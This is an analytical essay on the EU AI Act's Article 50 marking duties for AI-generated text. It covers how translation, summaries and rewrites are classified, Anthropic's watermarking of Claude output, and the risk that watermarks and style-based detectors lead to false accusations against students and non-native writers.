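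Under these examples, the student's corrected essay and translation are exempt, and the essay the model wrote from a title is not. Requests in between are harder to classify. If she asks the model to make her essay "sound professional", it may rewrite every sentence but keep every claim. Under paragraph 90, a material change of style takes this beyond standard editing, because the test is "meaning, style *or* intent". But the example of a rewrite that needs a mark changes style, structure *and* meaning, so it is unclear whether a thorough rewrite that preserves the meaning needs one.

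The stricter reading is probably safer for a provider, since paragraph 90 states the general test and the examples only illustrate it. But the guidelines are least clear on this task, where a clear answer would have the most practical effect. It is one of the most common things people ask a model to do with their own writing, and it can leave a strong watermark.

Summaries are a clearer case for marking because the model selects what to leave out, even when the summary is accurate. The guidelines similarly exclude from Article 50(2) systems used in internal analysis that "extract and structure data, but do not summarise it". A company can use a model to extract every payment date from its contracts without marking the output, but the exclusion no longer applies if the model also writes a paragraph on what the contracts have in common.

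### One system, two kinds of output

Under paragraph 92, if a system can both generate content and make minor alterations to it, the marking duty "will not apply to the content altered in a minor non-substantial manner". A provider therefore cannot permanently classify a chatbot as a writing tool or an editing tool, because only some of the text it produces in a conversation may need a mark.

The exemption also doesn't depend on what the user calls the task. Locize warns that a translation that condenses the source or gives it a new angle can fall under the marking duty. If a user asks for a "translation" and gets a loose adaptation, the Commission might want the result marked.

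The guidelines do not explain how to treat an answer that contains both exempt and non-exempt text. If the student asks the model to translate her essay into English and add a closing paragraph, paragraph 92 exempts only the translation. But paragraph 59 counts mixed human and AI content as synthetic, which suggests treating the answer as a whole. A provider could defend marking only the new paragraph, but marking the whole answer is simpler and carries no risk under Article 50(2).

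### How translation changed sides

On 8 May the European Commission (2026) published a draft of the guidelines for consultation. Its first example of changes that require marking was "AI-generated translations and summaries of text". The draft did not mention transcription. In July the Commission moved translation to the exempt list and added transcription to that list, but kept summaries among the changes that require marking.

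The Commission reached opposite conclusions about translation in the two versions, even though both use the same standard, in almost the same words: whether an edit materially affects meaning, style or intent.

The main objection on record came from the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks. AFME wrote in its *Consultation Response* (2026), dated 3 June, that the translation example "seems to contradict" the draft's own paragraphs on standard editing and substantial alteration. Its members, which work across borders, wanted to know whether the duty would apply to the translation or to the final document, and how a mark would fit with documents whose format is set by law, such as the key information sheets that investors receive with some financial products.

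AFME also argued more broadly that a change of structure or style should not generally count as substantial, and gave the example of a summary based only on the input. The Commission did not accept this, although the July text added some examples that AFME had requested on other points.

ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), a response from an association of small app developers, objected to statistical text watermarking in general, calling it a "research area" that should not be mandatory, and did not mention translation.

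The July guidelines give no reason for the reversal and mention stakeholder input only in general terms. Locize credits it to pushback in the consultation and cites a briefing by the law firm Covington, but that briefing summarised the May draft while the consultation was still open and reports no such pushback. AFME's complaint is a plausible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The Commission's examples about images suggest a wider shift from asking how much AI changed to asking whether the change could mislead someone. In May the Commission wanted marks on pictures in which AI had blurred faces, obscured the background or colourised a black-and-white image. In July it exempted all three, and it limited the mark for removing an object from a photograph to cases where the removal "changes meaning and substance". This shift would favour faithful translations, which change the wording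 of a text but keep its meaning.

### Is the exemption for translation sound?

Locize presents arguments for and against exempting translation. A faithful translation preserves the meaning by definition, so it fits the exemption for systems that do not substantially alter the semantics of the input. But the model generates every sentence of the translation, and its choices of terminology, register and sentence structure can be wrong, sometimes in ways that change the meaning.

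The second argument is weaker than it looks. A bad translation can alter the meaning of a text, but so can a bad grammar correction, and the guidelines exempt all grammar corrections. The possibility of error would justify checking translations, but it does not obviously justify a mark that cannot distinguish good translations from bad ones.

The wording of the Act does not clearly exempt translation. It exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof", which in ordinary English means they must substantially alter neither. Paragraph 91 likewise treats an alteration as substantial if AI has significantly manipulated the input data *or* its semantics. A translation preserves the semantics but replaces the wording of the input. The exemption for standard editing is no easier to apply, because standard editing "does not involve generating new content"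 and a translation is arguably new text. The Commission gives a single list of examples for both exemptions and does not say which one covers translation.

The Commission's conclusion can still be defended. A transcript also replaces all of its input, because it turns sound into text, and assistive technology may turn text into sound. If replacing the form of the input were enough to require a mark, neither could be exempt. The guidelines explain that assistive communication is exempt because it does not alter the meaning, and the same reason covers a faithful translation. Exempting such translations also suits the purpose of the duty, which the Commission describes as reducing deception, manipulation and fraud, because a reader of the student's translated essay is hardly deceived about what she thinks.

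One sentence in paragraph 94 of the guidelines supports the opposite view. It describes marking as focused on how content was created and "its artificial origin, not on who created the content". On that view, the student's authorship of the ideas does not matter, because the English wording has an artificial origin. Anthropic marks translations for much the same reason, that Claude chooses every word. However, the paragraph is about data protection, and its practical message is that providers should not process information about the creator in order to mark text, so treating it as a rule on translation would be a stretch.

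A paraphrase can preserve an essay's meaning just as well as a translation can. If preserving meaning exempts the translation, it should arguably exempt the paraphrase too, yet the general test counts a change of style against the paraphrase. One possible answer is that a translator tries to keep the author's style, while someone who asks for a rewrite usually wants a different one. This might justify treating the two tasks differently, but the exemption would then depend on how closely a translation follows the original, which a provider cannot easily check.

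A court could therefore reject the translation exemption, although that seems unlikely soon. Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their primary reference. A provider that leaves faithful translations unmarked takes a small legal risk under Article 50(2) that it could avoid by marking them, so a cautious company still has a reason to mark everything even after the Commission's change of mind.

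### The publisher's label

Article 50(4) sets a different rule, which applies to publishers rather than to the companies that make the models. An organisation or professional that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must visibly disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. This duty does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it.

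The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. According to its published answers on Article 50, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge of the subject and deliberately examine the substance of the text, not just its spelling. Locize, whose product includes a review process for translations, adds that the guidelines also require fact-checking, and that the exception no longer applies if AI rewords the text after the editor has approved it.

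The Commission gives an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that needs no label, provided that the translation "has undergone human review". This condition implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need a label, even though the provider of the translation system had no duty to mark it.

If a health ministry writes a notice about a contaminated medicine and has a model translate it into six languages, the model's provider does not have to mark any of the six versions. The ministry must tell readers that AI translated the notice unless a competent person checks the substance of each version and the ministry takes editorial responsibility.

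The two rules are compatible because they deal with different risks. A machine-readable mark helps people find out where a text came from, while the visible label shows that nobody has checked it. An unchecked translation of a safety notice can do harm even if a person wrote the original, so for that risk, human review matters more than how much of the wording the model chose.

The table compares the Commission's draft, AFME's proposal and the July guidelines with the publisher's rule. Some entries in the last column are inferences from the examples. Under Anthropic's policy, the text in every row would carry a watermark, however faint.

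| Task | May draft: provider's mark | AFME's proposal | July guidelines: provider's mark | Publisher's label on unreviewed public-interest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Probably not needed |
| Faithful translation | Required | Exempt | Exempt | Needed, by implication |
| Transcription of a conversation | Not listed | Not addressed | Exempt | Unclear |
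| Rewrite that changes style but keeps the meaning | Required under the general test | Generally exempt | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Required | Not addressed | Required | Needed |
| Summary | Required | Exempt if based only on the input | Required | Needed |
| New text from a title | Required | Required | Required | Needed |

These rules treat translation differently because the model supplies nearly all the words but almost none of the content. A rule based on the origin of the words covers translation, while one based on the origin of the content exempts it. The two approaches agree on spelling corrections and on essays written from a title. AFME wanted to apply the content test consistently, so its proposal would also exempt many summaries. The Commission applies that test to translation but still treats a summary as a new statement because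 the model has decided what to leave out.

### Short texts, code and the Code of Practice

Some output falls outside Article 50(2) whatever the task. The guidelines exclude "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", such as single words, image captions, descriptions of images for blind users and button labels. They set no word limit. A three-sentence email is longer than any of these examples, so Article 50(2) probably covers it, although a statistical watermark would almost certainly be undetectable in it. Even open-ended prose needed about 150 words to reach the threshold in the one-round calculation.

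The Act partly allows for this by requiring marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the limitations of each type of content. A provider does not have to use a technique that does not yet exist. For short answers, a provider may therefore have a marking duty that its watermark can only partly satisfy.

The Commission also does not require anyone to mark source code, including comments in ordinary language that form an integral part of it. Anthropic expects much of the watermark in code Claude writes to appear in such comments.

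A narrow business exemption also covers strictly technical output, such as engineering designs or internal process documents, if only a limited, predefined group of professionals will see it and the company does not intend to share it outside. A bank's internal technical manual might qualify, but a translated prospectus for investors would have to rely on the translation exemption instead.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, can hold signatories to stricter marking terms than the Commission's guidelines impose on other companies. According to Faegre Drinker, the Code generally requires "multilayered" machine-readable marking, meaning more than one technique at once. The May draft of the guidelines would normally have required everyone to combine techniques, on the grounds that no single one was good enough. In July the Commission dropped that position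 and allowed a single technique if it meets all the quality requirements.

The European Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so companies that sign it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. The Commission notes that those that don't sign may face more requests for information.

Combining techniques is difficult for plain text. ACT argued that metadata sent with an answer was the practical option for now. But metadata does not survive copying and pasting, and the July guidelines allow less robust metadata on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle. Because a chatbot's answers are meant to be copied, a provider probably could not meet the robustness requirement for them without some kind of watermark in the words, at least for longer texts.

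### Whether a provider may mark exempt text

Paragraph 92 removes the duty to mark some output, but nothing in the guidelines' treatment of Article 50(2) forbids a provider from marking it anyway. Anthropic can therefore follow the guidelines and still watermark every translation.

The technical provisions let a provider apply the mark in the underlying model, during text generation, or afterwards in the finished product. Companies that build on someone else's model can rely on the mark it already applies. If a small firm builds a translation app on Claude, the firm is the app's provider and has no duty to mark faithful translations. Its customers will still receive watermarked text, because Anthropic marks Claude's output.

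The reliability requirement is harder to reconcile with uniform marking. The European Commission defines reliability as the ability to identify AI-generated or manipulated content accurately and to distinguish it from other content. Under paragraph 59, manipulation counts only when it goes beyond standard editing and the other exceptions. A faithful translation is therefore "other content", and a detector that reports it as AI-generated misclassifies it by the Commission's own criteria.

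This falls well short of a prohibition, because the definition concerns technical performance and a detector that reports only the presence of Claude's watermark can do so accurately. But under the guidelines, detection tools should also give people a readable result on whether content "has been AI-generated or manipulated". For an exempt translation, a plain yes would conflict with the Commission's classification, and a plain no would hide that a model chose every word.

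## What a detected mark proves, and the cost of false attribution

A positive result from a detector can also lead to false attribution, which is treating a person's own work as written by AI. Occasionally the detector will report a watermark in text the model never touched, which is a false positive. Even when the detector is right that a model processed the text, the reader may wrongly conclude that the model wrote it.

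Anthropic says that its watermark "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" It adds in its help article that people may excerpt marked text or combine it with other material. If the student quotes two long paragraphs from a news story that Claude translated, she brings Claude's watermark into an essay she typed herself.

Some explanations of watermarks overstate what a mark proves. In *On AI Text Watermarking*, Erz (2026) tells his blog readers that if a text shows Anthropic's watermark, "we know that it hasn't been written by a human", and that a text with no pattern very probably has a human author. Erz, who studies text analysis, admits that he is simplifying, but his first statement is wrong about a person's proofread book with a faint trace of the watermark, and misleading about the student's translated essay. His second is wrong about text from the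 many models that have no watermark. If a specialist equates "processed by Claude" with "not human", a busy teacher could easily do the same.

### A thousand essays

Suppose a university department checks 1,000 essays. A model drafted 100, students wrote 300 themselves and then had a model translate or rework them, and the other 600 involved no model. The detector flags 90% of the drafted essays, 60% of the translated or reworked ones and 0.1% of those that involved no model. These numbers are illustrative.

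| Essays | Number | Flagged if the provider marks everything | Flagged if it leaves transformed text unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by a model | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Student's own, translated or reworked | 300 | 180 | 0.3 |
| Untouched | 600 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 271 | about 91 |
| AI-drafted share of the flagged essays | | 33% | 99% |

Under uniform marking, a teacher who took every flag to mean "AI wrote this" would be right for 90 students and wrong for 181. On average, fewer than one of these mistakes would come from a false positive. In the rest, the detector would have correctly found a watermark in a student's own work.

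Even with a perfect detector, which would flag all 400 drafted and transformed essays and none of the untouched ones, only a quarter of the flagged essays would be AI-drafted.

A flag supports one explanation over another only to the extent that the first produces flags more often. The detector flags drafted essays 900 times as often as untouched ones (90% against 0.1%), so a flag is very strong evidence that a model was involved. But it flags drafted essays only 1.5 times as often as transformed ones (90% against 60%). The department started with one drafted essay for every three transformed ones, so a flag shifts the odds that an essay was drafted rather than transformed from 1:3 to 1:2. A perfect detector would flag both kinds equally often, so a flag would not help the teacher tell which one she has.

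A flag is also weaker evidence of AI drafting in classes where more students need help with English. If only 50 students had used a model on their own work and 850 had used none, about three quarters of the flagged essays would be AI-drafted. If 600 had used one on their own work, as might happen in a department with many international students, the share would fall to a fifth.

The 99% in the table is a best case. It holds only if nobody gets an unmarked essay by disguising a request for new text as a translation, and if the provider may leave all 300 transformed essays unmarked. But the Commission's guidelines require a mark on rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. If half of the 300 are rewrites of that kind, the detector flags about 181 essays, and half of those are AI-drafted.

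### Whether a stronger mark means more

A translation usually carries a weaker watermark than open-ended prose, so a teacher might try to tell them apart by the detector's score. In the one-round calculation for 800 words, the expected z was 7.1 for open-ended prose and 2.8 for a translation. If the threshold were raised from 3.09 to 5, the detector would still flag about 98% of the AI-drafted essays but only about 1% of the translations.

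This works only if all the texts are about the same length and nobody has edited them. A 5,000-word translation also reaches a z of 7.1. Dividing the evidence by the number of words would correct for length, but not for texts that mix human and model writing. In the same calculation, an essay with 40% of its words drafted by a model and the rest by the student has the same average score per word as a translation that came entirely from the model. If a student changes one word in ten of an AI-drafted essay, its z falls to about 4.2, so the stricter threshold would usually miss it.

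A strong mark on a short text is therefore some evidence that the model wrote the text freely. It is not proof, because a detector measures only the words and not how they were produced.

### The missing error rates

The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or false negatives, the figures it said matter most for teachers and editors. In early December, Anthropic's help article still gave no error rate. The 17% that Rijo reported for OpenAI's textGrain is a detection rate and does not measure false positives.

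The false positive rate matters less under uniform marking than The Next Web suggests. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% in the example would still leave the AI-drafted share of flagged essays at 33%. The rate would matter more if the provider left transformed text unmarked, because the same increase would then lower that share from 99% to 91%. False positives also matter a great deal to the students affected. At a rate of 0.1%, a million untouched essays would leave 1,000 students with a flag they cannot explain.

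The false positive rate is probably low. According to an article from the United Nations University, human writing is unlikely to match a model's watermark by accident, because the texts a model could plausibly write far outnumber those that match. The provider can also choose how strict the detector is by setting its threshold. But the theory assumes that each word's scores are random and independent, which may not hold for formulaic writing. If a lab report repeats a phrase twenty times, the phrase gets the same scores each time, so a phrase that scores high by chance counts twenty times unless the detector ignores repeats. A test on real human essays would show whether Anthropic's detector handles this well.

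Companies that sell style-based detectors publish false positive rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a rate of 0.004%, or one in 25,000, for the company's own product on academic essays, and quotes 0.51% from Turnitin, whose software many universities use. Each company measured its own rate on text that no model had touched, so neither rate shows how often the software flags a student's own essay after a model has corrected it.

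### What remains when there is no watermark

If Anthropic stopped marking translations, a style-based detector could still produce the false attribution that the exemption was meant to prevent. How often this would happen depends on how these detectors classify human writing edited by a model, and their handling of such text has changed a lot since early 2025.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, collected 300 human texts from before language models were in wide use. They had five models polish the texts to different degrees, then tested 12 detectors on them. Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched texts. When Llama-2-7B was instructed to make extremely minor changes, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the resulting texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Some detectors flagged only slightly more texts when the polishing was heavier. One based on RoBERTa,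 an older language model, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing.

The Llama-2 figures probably overstate the problem, because that model seems to have changed the text more than it should have. Saha and Feizi discarded any version whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. Each model should have produced 1,200 versions across the four degrees of polishing, but only 744 from Llama-2-7B remained, compared with 1,152 from GPT-4o. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of the texts with extremely minor edits by Llama-2, and between 25% and 32% of those edited by the other models. A teacher could not rely on a detector that flags even 25% of such texts.

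Pangram has since moved away from labeling text only as human or AI. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai, Emi and colleagues, most of them Pangram employees, trained a model to estimate how heavily AI has edited a text. They had AI models edit human texts using a set of 303 instructions and measured how far each result was from its original. They then trained EditLens to predict that distance from the edited text alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for Pangram's earlier detector and 75% for GPTZero.

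Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested EditLens on a much larger scale in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. Three open models edited 980 human documents under 31 instructions, producing 273,420 texts, which a small public version of EditLens then sorted. The table shows five of the eight types of edit.

| Type of edit | Labelled human | Labelled AI-edited | Labelled AI-generated |
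|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.7% | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| Tone | 4.4% | 67.2% | 28.4% |
| Structure | 3.5% | 61.9% | 34.6% |
| Clarity | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |

If a student asks a model only for corrections, this kind of detector is now unlikely to label her essay AI-generated. If she asks it to make her main idea clearer, the risk is more than one in three, even though every idea in the essay is hers. The risk also depends heavily on which model she uses. Across all types of edit, EditLens labelled 40% of Llama's edits as AI-generated but only 12% of those by GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

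Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found higher rates with commercial detectors. They had Gemini 3 Flash "refine" published abstracts from four academic fields. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the bodies of the articles, the rates were 97% and 84%. Pangram flagged new abstracts only about 1.5 times as often as refined ones, the same ratio as in the example of the 1,000 essays.

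Karr and colleagues instructed Gemini to rewrite abstracts, improve the prose and make it sound more human. They describe the refined abstracts as light edits that stand in for what academic guidelines allow, but their instructions called for more than light editing. The results are good evidence that detectors often flag thoroughly polished text, but they provide little evidence about proofreading.

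None of these three tests covers translation, the task for which a watermark exemption would matter most. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) included it in a small trial of Pangram. GPT-5.5 proofread, copyedited, restructured and translated passages of about 100 words from ten papers published in 2022, among other tasks. The organisers report that Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses, which seem to include translation, although the organisers class it as borderline. But even if Pangram flagged a quarter of all such translations, a sample of ten would contain no flags about one time in 18. It is still largely unknown how often a style-based detector would flag the student's translated essay.

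### How much a model changes when asked only to correct

Corrections change a text's style less than other edits do. Shan and colleagues measured 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary and the share of long words. On average, no feature shifted by more than 0.3 standard deviations when the instruction was to correct grammar, while the largest shift for clarity edits was 0.7. The paper's overall figure for one feature, the share of content words, conflicts with its breakdown by type of edit, so the results for individual features deserve less weight than the general pattern.

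Thai and colleagues found the same order with Grammarly, a writing assistant. They applied nine of its built-in commands to 197 human-written texts and scored the results with EditLens. "Fix any mistakes" had the mildest effect, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" had the strongest.

EditLens labelled more than half of the grammar edits in the Shan study as AI-edited. One likely reason is that the researchers paired every instruction with a target of changing 30%, 50% or 70% of the text, which is more than proofreading normally involves. The study contained 8,820 grammar edits, but the model changed a fifth of the words or less in only 6,416 texts of any kind, so more than a quarter of the grammar edits must have changed over a fifth of the words. Among the texts with the fewest changes, EditLens labelled 58% human, 42% AI-edited and 0.1% AI-generated.

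Heavier editing adds words that the model overuses. Across all the edits in the study, "notably" was 27 times as common as in the human texts, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times. A teacher who recognises this pattern may suspect AI without using any software.

### Labels between human and AI

A detector that can report "AI-edited" avoids some false attributions, but a university loses most of that benefit if it treats every label other than "human" as an offence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI use too raised both rates, and raised Pangram's a lot. Counting "mixed" and also accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold.

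The labels still measure changes in wording. Pangram demonstrates its software on three ChatGPT edits of a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. The software labels the paragraph lightly edited when ChatGPT was asked to clean it up for a literary journal, moderately edited when asked to make the language more vibrant, and fully AI when asked to rewrite it in Ishiguro's style. Someone who sees only "fully AI" cannot tell that a person wrote the original paragraph.

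An essay with one paragraph rewritten by AI can also get the same overall score as an essay that AI polished lightly throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) separates how much of a text AI has edited from how intensely it edited those parts, and it scores each word, so the word scores for these two essays would differ. Those scores could help a teacher ask a better question about the editing, but they cannot show where the ideas came from.

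A detector can also label the same sentence differently when the text around it changes, as Pangram did in trials described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). Pangram also rated a 2024 journal article 93% human, although the article attributes many of its passages to ChatGPT. The trials were too few to give an error rate, but they are a reason not to accuse anyone over a single highlighted sentence.

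### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of them, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%. The detectors of the time flagged plain, predictable wording as AI, so the essays looked more human after a model had edited them.

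That result no longer describes the leading products. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. The paper gives an overall rate of 0.04% but no separate figure for non-native writers. Pangram has probably reduced the bias greatly, but an independent test on recent essays by second-language students would be better evidence.

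These writers are still at risk because they are more likely to ask a model for translation or heavy polishing, which can affect the results of today's detectors. In the Liang study, a model's edits protected them from being flagged, but in the study by Karr and colleagues, edits caused flags on abstracts that had none before. Even a detector with no false positives on untouched writing would not help a student whose essay it correctly identifies as AI-edited.

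The problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested general-purpose models as detectors on Arabic articles. GPT-4o correctly classified 99% of the unedited human articles, but only 87% after Llama-3-70B had polished them at a 25% setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by almost 50% on articles polished by Llama-3-70B. Few institutions would use a chatbot as their official detector, but a teacher might well paste an essay into one and ask whether AI wrote it.

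### Accusations

The largest documented case in which detector scores led to penalties comes from academic publishing. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copyediting and similar peripheral changes. The organisers used scores from the detector Pangram to reject 178 of about 970 submissions without review and normally without appeal. They rejected 77 of these on the score alone and the rest on the score combined with other factors, such as whether the authors had declared their use of AI. They said they would reject another 123 papers unless the authors proved that they had followed the policy.

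Nobody has shown how many of these authors had written their own papers. Among other precautions, the organisers had Pangram score shorter passages, which cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 43% to 13%. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference scored 50% or higher, so false positives on text untouched by AI were probably rare. Authors who had a model heavily rewrite their own argument are harder to judge. NeurIPS concedes that authors who believe they used AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who broke the policy. It decided that the authors should bear the burden of telling the two apart.

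That is defensible if the venue announced in advance that people must write the prose. An author who had a model rewrite the whole paper broke that rule, regardless of who supplied the ideas. It would be much harder to defend if the rule required only that the ideas be the author's own, because neither a style score nor a watermark measures who came up with the ideas.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says someone accused him of using AI for an old post. The detector Pangram rated the section in question 100% AI-written with high confidence, and deBoer got the same result when he checked. He says no model writes or edits anything he publishes. If that is true, the result was an ordinary false positive, but he expected that his word would not convince other people.

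In another case, the accusation came from the chief executive of Pangram, a detector company. In a post quoted in Tim Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, he said that a British newspaper journalist was "increasingly relying on AI", citing nine of the journalist's articles from two weeks in February that Pangram had classified as fully AI-generated. Requarth does not try to settle whether the accusation was true. Pangram's own Ishiguro demonstration shows that its detector can label a person's draft "fully AI" after a heavy rewrite, so the label could not establish how the journalist had worked.

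There is less direct evidence from classrooms. Karr and colleagues warn that students could be punished for acceptable editing, but they studied published abstracts, not disciplinary cases.

No comparable accusation based on Claude's watermark seems to have become public so far, which is unsurprising while Anthropic restricts access to the detector. But Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, an article for IBM, reports that some users already see the watermark as a "scarlet letter" and expect disgrace if anyone finds it in their writing. He replies that it is invisible and that only a special tool can detect it. That is true, but it will not reassure the student much, since her university may have that tool.

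*The Stamp of Shame*, by the editing firm Lex Academic, wrongly tells researchers that the watermark is "irremovable". A full rewrite removes it. The paper's claim that the watermark can survive proofreading is misleading for texts of ordinary length. The firm sells human editing and benefits from the alarm. Still, researchers who believe these claims may avoid legitimate help with their English, so the watermark could harm them even if nobody ever accuses them.

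A watermark could make some accusations harder to answer than a style score does. DeBoer could reply that Pangram was wrong, and many readers know that style-based detectors make mistakes. If the student says "I wrote this essay myself" and the university then finds Claude's watermark, she looks like a liar, although both the statement and the detection are correct. To clear herself, she would have to show what Claude did. The NeurIPS organisers asked authors for a version history with one checkpoint before the AI edits and one just after, and an analysis showing that the edits added no new substance. The student could offer her Portuguese draft, if she kept it, but the teacher would need to read Portuguese or trust another translation to compare the draft with the essay.

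## The claims of writers, readers and others

The watermark burdens the student if she has to show her Portuguese draft to defend an essay she wrote. Whether she should have to accept that burden depends on what other people gain from the watermark. Her teacher, readers of translated news and companies that train models on web text each want something different from it.

### A tool that serves someone else

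*Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, makes the writer's case most bluntly. The blogger calls it offensive that "anything other than my needs" should influence the text a tool writes for him. He accepts compromises between speed, cost and quality because all three matter to him as a user, but a watermark does nothing for him. Claude adds it even in private conversations that only the user will read.

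The blogger also argues that watermarks reduce quality, because no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and a watermark must sometimes replace the best word with a worse one. This is a fair criticism of watermarks that favour a "green" list of words, the technique he describes. It does not apply to SynthID-Text in its normal setting, which on average leaves each word as likely as the model made it. Language models normally use chance to choose words, so an objection to chance choosing between "pineapple" and "bananas", his example, applies to text without a watermark too. He is right that Gemini's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude test of quality, since few people would mark an answer down for naming the less suitable fruit.

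The objection about control remains even if quality is unaffected. It goes too far as an absolute principle, because providers already limit what their models do for the sake of other people, for example by refusing to help build weapons. But a refusal only affects what the user receives, while a watermark leaves evidence of how the user works in text that they may sign and publish. Claude's users can't see the watermark or switch it off. The public may have a good enough reason to override the writer's wishes when a model writes a whole essay, but it is hard to think of one when the model only proofreads a letter.

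James Padolsey, a developer whom Daring Fireball quotes, compares AI help to calculators and spellcheckers. He argues that nobody treats a sum differently because a machine worked it out, and he sees no principled reason to treat help as suspect only once the tool can write a whole sentence. The comparison works well for proofreading but badly for an essay that a model writes from a title, where the reader may care who did the thinking. Translation falls in between because the writer did the thinking, but a text can be translated in many ways, whereas a sum has one answer.

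### What the watermark gives away

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected on privacy grounds. The Next Web quotes him defending "your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". Anthropic replies that nobody can use the watermark or its key to recover anything about the user, their organisation or their chats. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector likewise reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not reveal prompts or conversations.

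This is a good answer for private chats, because someone would need both the text and access to the detector to learn anything, and the provider's own record of the conversation is a much bigger threat to private thoughts. It also holds for anonymous writing. If an employee leaks an unsigned memo that Claude translated, no one can use the watermark to identify her.

However, most essays, job applications and articles have the writer's name on them. If a detector finds a watermark in the student's signed essay, her teacher learns that she used Claude, even if the watermark itself doesn't identify her. The teacher might also guess at something the student had chosen not to mention, such as dyslexia.

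The size of this risk depends on who can use the detector. Anthropic already offers it to educational organisations and plans to widen access. According to The Next Web, the investor Bill Gurley complained that if only Anthropic can read the mark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Opening the detector to everyone would meet his objection, but it would let any employer or hostile reader check a named person's writing.

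### What writers lose when readers find out

Exposure matters more because readers often mind AI help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which names the experimenters as Schilke and Reimann, also describes a study by Rae in which people trusted the quality of the text just as much after disclosure, but saw its creator as less qualified and thought less effort had gone into it. Rae's result is more worrying for a student, since a teacher uses an essay to judge the person who wrote it.

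Readers' distrust of AI-written content seems to depend on the setting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust such content when they believe they are reading a mix of AI-generated and human-written text. A set of student essays fits that description.

The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. In the news study *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a one-line disclosure led to about the same trust and subscription rates as no disclosure, while a detailed one lowered both. Most of the participants interviewed still preferred the detailed version or the option to ask for details. Lower trust is not necessarily bad for readers, who may have trusted the article too much before, but it gives writers a reason not to disclose.

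In these experiments, people were told openly about the use of AI. A teacher who finds a watermark learns about the AI use after the writer has said nothing, which probably looks worse. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) suggests that writers who disclose using AI to overcome a language barrier can present it as a practical accessibility aid. This is a plausible recommendation, not a measured effect. The student could write "translated from my Portuguese with Claude" at the top of her essay. A watermark alone gives the teacher a reason for distrust and can't include the explanation that might reduce it.

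### People who need the help

OpenAI raised a similar worry in August 2024, saying its research suggested that a text watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers. The Wall Street Journal reported that month, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, that the company had debated a watermark for about two years and had had one ready for about a year. The same day, OpenAI explained why it was holding back in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was accurate and survived local changes, but users could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also said that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a large enough volume of text.

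OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, which retells the Journal's story, says that in a survey OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But some ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark. Both results make sense if people want to check others' writing without having their own checked.

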